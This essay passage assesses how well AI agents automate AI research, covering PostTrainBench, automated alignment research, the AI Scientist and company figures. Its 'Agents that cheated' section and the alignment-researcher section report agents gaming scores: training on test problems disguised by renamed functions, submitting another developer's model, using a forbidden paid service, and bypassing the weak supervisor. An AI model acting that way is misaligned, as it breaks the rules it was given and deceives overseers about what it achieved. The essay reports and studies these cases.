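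The task is a borderline case between improving computers and designing AI. The code trains an AI model, but that model has to stay the same, so Claude was optimising a program. The test doesn't show whether Claude would have known which model to train.

### Post-training against a fixed score

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a more useful model. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it write files, run programs and search the web. Each agent had ten hours and a single H100 chip to raise one base model's score on one test, and it got no starter code or training data. Four small base models and seven tests made 28 combinations.

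In one recorded run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a base model from Google's Gemma family to write short programs, which the base model could not do at first. The agent found a public collection of programming exercises, wrote a training script and added a filter to remove test questions from the training data. Its first training run used about 203,000 examples and ran out of time after almost six hours. The agent then cut the examples to 20,000 and fixed a missing file, and the trained model solved 28.7 per cent of the test problems. A last run with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3 per cent, after 9 hours and 20 minutes and $4.62 in fees for the agent's model.

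The table gives average percentage scores for Claude Opus 4.6, which was the best agent overall, and for the developers' own post-trained versions of the same base models. The "with examples" column gives the base models' scores when a few solved questions are placed before each new one.

| Test | Base models | Base models with examples | After Opus 4.6's training | Developers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
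| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Calling software tools | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| School arithmetic | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Medical dialogue | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Short programs | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

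The average gives more weight to tests on which the developers' own post-training gained less, so a point in competition mathematics counts about three times as much as a point in calling tools. Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' average. But the models it trained scored only 5 points higher than the same base models given a few solved questions, and the gain in calling tools accounts for that whole lead. On the other six tests, ten hours of training helped about as much as the solved questions did. Rank and colleagues think much of the easy improvement comes from teaching a model to follow instructions and put its answers in the right format, so the agents may have taught their models little new.

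Agents beat the developers in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained one of Google's Gemma models to score 89 per cent on a test of calling tools, while Google's own version scored 67. Agents also beat the developers of another small model on the same test, by 91 to 84. These wins are less surprising than they look, since Google wanted a model that could do many things and the agent trained it for one. The developers' lead on most tests partly reflects compute, since they had thousands of GPU hours.

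All the agents relied mainly on the most familiar method, training the model to imitate good answers. Only Claude models also tried trial-and-error training, and they used it only as a second stage. Agents rewrote their scripts up to ten times, but they were mostly optimising a known method by changing its data and settings. Some stopped with most of their ten hours unused.

These results date from March 2026, when scores were rising quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had averaged 9.9 per cent, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, had averaged 17.1 per cent. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) runs newer agents on the same 28 combinations, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that have raised scores by organising the agent's work, for example by keeping a record of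 which data helped. One of them, AutoTrainess, gives the agent procedures based on human expertise in training, so its success partly reflects what people know about post-training.

### Agents that cheated

The rules of PostTrainBench forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model. Another language model checked each agent's code for violations, and flagged runs got only the base model's score. It flagged Opus 4.6 in 12 of 84 runs, more than any other agent. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, repeatedly failed to train one base model and then submitted the finished version made by that model's developer.

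GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a different rule by using a paid OpenAI service to create training data, when it was allowed to use the service only for evaluation. About two and a half hours into one run, it noted this restriction and looked for other data. After more than four hours of failed training, it used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues think the instruction was probably no longer in the text available to the agent.

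The best agent also broke the rules most often, but this is weak evidence that better agents break them more, since Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and the judge never flagged it. The judge may also have missed violations or flagged runs that had none. Even when a task has a clear score, someone has to check that the agent achieved it in the intended way, and this gets harder as agents become better at finding shortcuts.

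### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open alignment problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. According to Anthropic, the agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings.

A natural scale for this problem runs from the weak supervisor's own performance to what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. For example, if the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right and the strong model trained on correct answers gets 80, a method that brings the strong model to 70 using only the weak model's answers has recovered half of the gap.

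Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in around a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of compute and a combined 800 hours of work. If the two researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents worked ten times as long, but their compute cost about $22 an hour, which is probably less than the researchers cost.

This is stronger evidence of research ability than the training-code task, because the agents designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic acknowledges that the method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those it sells. The agents also gamed the score. In a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it bypassed the weak supervisor. In a programming task, another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the correct answer.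 Neither trick would work where nobody has the answers, which is where people want a weak model to supervise a strong one.

### Research without a fixed score

Kirgis and colleagues tested a less structured kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

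Two cases are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may prefer their own method. But they also know the subject well enough to see when an experiment misses the point. The agents failed to produce answers that a specialist would accept, although they could apparently get programs to work, which earlier systems could not.

A more favourable result comes from the AI Scientist, a system that Chris Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026. It proposes ideas, searches published papers to see whether the ideas are new, writes and runs the experiments, and then writes a paper with graphs and references. An automatic reviewer scores the paper. The team sent three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The human reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-generated,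 but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned.

The workshop's standard for acceptance was real but fairly low. It accepts around 70 per cent of submissions, while the main conference accepts about 30 per cent. People also picked the three papers from a larger number the system had written. The workshop asked for negative results, and the successful paper reported that a training method had not helped. This suits a system that can easily try many ideas, since most ideas fail. Peer reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting enough to present. They seldom repeat the experiments, and they don't assess whether the finding would help anyone build a better model.

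Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly. Its staff collected 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview's better in 64 per cent.

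Anthropic points out that choosing moments when people had gone wrong favours the models. For 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A model that can often improve on people's mistakes but seldom on their good decisions might be a helpful adviser, but it could not yet replace the researchers.

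### What the companies report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems. The figures are all self-reported, and outsiders can't check the records behind them.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the rating scale behind these figures, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large portions of a task under close direction. None had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal documents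 and messages.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. However, the index measures who does the work, and a company could hand a quarter of its work to AI without finishing any sooner.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that research staff used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour,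 but rarely used agents for high-level planning. A person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

OpenAI's newer figures, published in November, show that agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Success varied a great deal with the type of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

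Anthropic also describes its plans in the prospectus it published in October for selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the document, concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that the prospectus also lists this as a risk, because the models' abilities might advance faster than safety work. The plan is probably sincere, since there are legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus, but it doesn't measure how much Claude contributes now.

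Better measurements would cover the effects of automation as well as its extent. Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that tests of ability may not reflect what happens in a real company. One measure they propose is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of wages. This share should rise if a company is replacing researchers with machines, but it would also rise if the company bought more chips for training.

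### More code without twice the progress

The gains Anthropic reports from AI are largest for code output, smaller for productivity, and smallest for the pace of AI progress. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, and Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. It found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress.

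In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Naam examined OpenAI's data and found that its models' results on the company's real research tasks were flat, even as the models improved on other measures. OpenAI later published the share of tasks that agents finish alone, which has clearly risen. But this share measures how often agents need human help, so it could keep rising without research speeding up.

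One likely reason is that other parts of the work have not sped up. If writing and testing code took half of a researcher's time and agents made that half ten times faster, the whole job would take 55 per cent as long, so research would go only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, and that its staff have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. Some of the extra code also does things nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one type of software error, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. This work was useful, but it does not amount to four years of AI research.

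Compute is another likely reason. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company had also been adding chips, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents. And if each advance is harder to find than the last, a company may need faster research just to maintain its pace of progress, as chip makers have needed more engineers to maintain theirs. Steady progress is therefore compatible with a large contribution from AI, but it is evidence against a contribution already large enough to cause an explosion. This agrees with Cunningham's estimate that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

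### Easy to check or easy to do

AI systems appear to be better at improving computers than at designing AI. They can speed up training code more than a skilled person does in a day, but specialists rejected their answers to open research questions. This could be because designing intelligence is especially hard, or because AI systems do well wherever they can check their results and computer engineering happens to have more checkable problems. Sorting the evidence by both task and ease of checking helps to separate these explanations.

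| | Quick, clear check | Slow or disputed check |
|---|---|---|
| Improving computers | Kernels, scheduling and training code: useful to very large gains | Chip layout: in use at Google, but critics dispute that it beats older methods |
| Designing AI | Post-training: less than half the developers' average score. Supervision by a weak model: 97 per cent of the gap | Unpublished research questions: both answers rejected |

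Most discussions compare the top-left cell of this table with the bottom-right, but those differ in both respects, so the other two cells are more informative. When Anthropic gave its agents a question about training AI and a clear score, they did much better than the two researchers, which supports the second explanation. The Darwin Gödel Machine also improved considerably once it had tests to measure itself against. AlphaChip supports that explanation a little too, since even a computer engineering problem became contentious when outsiders could not repeat the comparison.

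PostTrainBench fits less well. Every test had a score, but the agents gained very little in mathematics and short programs, where a computer could check the answers exactly, so a clear score was not enough. The agents had only ten hours and one chip, far less than the developers had, so the result doesn't show that designing AI is especially hard either. OpenAI's November figures raise a similar problem for computer engineering, which includes software for running models. One can measure that software's speed and test its output, but agents still failed at three quarters of the complex tasks. The length and complexity of a job seem to matter separately from its subject and scoring.

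To separate the explanations properly, researchers would have to compare tasks that take people equally long and give agents and people the same compute. They could also give agents computer engineering work that is hard to check, such as deciding what kind of chip to build for AI models that don't exist yet. Experts would judge the proposals without knowing who wrote them, and the chips' commercial success would provide a second measure some years later. If agents did as badly as they did in Kirgis and colleagues' study, they would be struggling with unclear goals in general. If they did well, there would be more reason to think that designing AI has a difficulty of its own.

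Researchers could also look for an AI problem with a clear score whose solution requires a new idea. Anthropic argues that such ideas matter less than people suppose, because discoveries like the transformer come years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But the company also says it is unclear whether present training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose good problems. One test would be to train a model only on text from before 2017, then ask it to find a network that predicts text better than an LSTM as compute grows. The score would be exact, and researchers would already know that at least one good answer exists. If the model found the transformer, or something as good, that would show that a clear score can be enough even for a major discovery. If it only produced slightly better LSTMs, given as much compute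 as the original researchers had used, then checkability could not fully explain which tasks AI systems do well.
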